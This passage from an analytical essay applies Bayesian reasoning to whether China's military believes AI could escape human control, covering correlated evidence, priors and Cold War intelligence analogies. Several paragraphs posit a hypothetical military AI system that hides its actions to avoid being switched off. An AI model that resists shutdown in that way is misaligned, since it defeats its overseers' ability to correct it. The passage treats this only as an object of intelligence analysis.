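The general warnings have little effect on the estimate in this example because the analyst treats all of them together as one piece of evidence. Suppose a less careful analyst collects 100 such articles and multiplies the odds by 1.06 for each one. Using the unrounded ratio, this multiplies the odds by about 223 in total. With the other three pieces of evidence unchanged, the estimate rises from 22 per cent to about 98 per cent.

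This analyst is almost certain that the PLA believes AI could escape control, mainly because of articles that an army without that belief would still have published nine times out of ten. An analyst who started at only 5 per cent and made the same error would finish at about 93 per cent.

The articles are not independent, so multiplying their ratios is a mistake. Multiplication is valid only if, given whether the PLA believes in escape, the appearance of one article doesn't change the probability of the next. But PLA writers answer to the same editors, repeat approved phrases and borrow from the same American reports. Once *PLA Daily* has printed one warning about runaway drones, another is likely whatever the PLA believes about escape.

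The correct ratio for the second article compares how probable its warning is under each hypothesis, given the first warning. If that probability is 0.99 under both, the ratio is 1 and the second article adds no evidence. If the same is true of every later article, all 100 count as one and the estimate stays at 22 per cent. Real collections are probably somewhere in between. For instance, if the 100 articles came from five separate judgements that others then copied, the estimate would be about 26 per cent, much closer to 22 than to 98.

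The careless analyst has also ignored every article that contained no warning. If each article on military AI were a separate test, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 of containing a warning, the probabilities of its containing none would be 0.05 and 0.10, a likelihood ratio of one half. Eight articles without a warning would then outweigh 100 with one. The surveys of PLA writing seldom give the counts needed for this calculation.

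Analysts' readings can also depend on one another. A former member of Team B told WGBH that a panel appointed by Carter's national security adviser had reached very similar conclusions within a couple of years. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both groups studied the same Soviet books and counted the same missiles, as they presumably did. Friel (2012), a Cold War paper that became available online decades later, cites Pipes and an earlier writer, Leon Goure, to support its account of Soviet doctrine. Treating Pipes, Goure and Friel as three independent sources on what Moscow believed would therefore count at least one reading twice.

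### Changing the starting figure and one ratio

The starting figure of 20 per cent is invented, like the other numbers, and reasonable people could start much lower or higher. Someone might start at 5 per cent because few large organizations plan for a danger that has never occurred, or at 50 per cent because China's civilian regulator already describes AI escape in its published framework.

The ratio for missing precautions is also open to dispute, because it assumes that an establishment that feared escape would probably take precautions that outsiders could see. But the PLA may keep its precautions secret, and the General Staff's reading of the American silos shows how easily a missing precaution can mislead. If the PLA would usually hide its precautions, the chance of seeing none even though it believes in escape might be 0.6 instead of 0.3.

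| Starting estimate | Result if precautions would probably be visible (0.3 against 0.7) | Result if they would probably be hidden (0.6 against 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 20% | 22% | 36% |
| 50% | 53% | 69% |

The four original ratios multiply to only about 1.13, so the final estimate is always close to the starting one. Two analysts who disagreed beforehand would still disagree after reading all the evidence, even if both interpreted it correctly. An analyst who reports only "22 per cent" is therefore mostly reporting an opinion formed before reading the evidence. Publishing the starting figure and the ratios along with the result is more honest, and it lets others replace the numbers they don't accept.

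Changing only the figure for hidden precautions raises the estimate from 22 to 36 per cent, more than any number of repeated warnings should raise it. To improve the estimate, analysts should therefore prioritise finding out whether a military's precautions would be visible if it had them over collecting more articles.

The probabilities in this estimate are invented, so the second digit of "22 per cent" is not meaningful and nobody should treat the result as a measurement. Using numbers still helps, because analysts who avoid them also have to decide how much a text counts, and they can do it without noticing. An analyst who writes that "numerous PLA sources warn" of runaway AI may be making the hundredfold error, which is harder to spot in words than in numbers.

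### Texts that would move the estimate most

A text changes the estimate a lot if it is much more probable under one hypothesis than the other, even if it is improbable under both. Suppose a restricted PLA textbook, reviewed by several departments, explained how a Chinese command system might hide its actions to avoid being switched off. An analyst might give this a probability of only 0.1 even if the PLA believes in escape, since few armies write down such things. But if the PLA only distrusts its weapons, the probability might be 0.005. The ratio is 20, so finding the textbook would raise the estimate from 22 per cent to about 85. Failing to find one would lower it only to about 20, because the analyst didn't expect to find one under either hypothesis.

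The ratio is so high because this imaginary textbook is written for officers, not foreigners, and describes one of the PLA's own AI systems defeating attempts to correct it. A signed article in *PLA Daily* that described the same system would have a smaller ratio, but it would still be stronger evidence than any further general warning.

A text could also count strongly against belief in escape. If a restricted manual told staff officers to leave general-purpose agents running unattended on command networks, because operators could always switch them off, an analyst might judge the probability of finding such a manual to be 0.05 if the PLA believes in escape and 0.25 if it doesn't. Finding it would then lower the estimate from 22 per cent to about 5. Reassurances that the commander has the final say would barely change the estimate, because *PLA Daily* would print them whether or not the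 PLA believes in escape.

Texts of this kind sometimes reach outsiders. An Afghan colonel who attended the Soviet General Staff Academy in the 1970s copied its lectures and later gave them to the US government. Hines found that they reflected little confidence in winning a nuclear war. They were probably better evidence on that question than a shelf of openly published books on Soviet doctrine.

Militaries have the strongest reason to hide the texts that would reveal most about their beliefs. Soviet engineers developed Dead Hand, a system meant to launch missiles automatically if an American attack had killed the country's leaders. Former officials disagreed about whether it was ever fully deployed. Announcing the system might have helped to deter an attack, but Moscow kept it secret, perhaps because an announcement would have revealed doubts about whether the leadership could respond in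 time. A PLA plan for an AI that resists shutdown would reveal a similar doubt about command, and outsiders may not see such a plan until long after the question of control has been settled.
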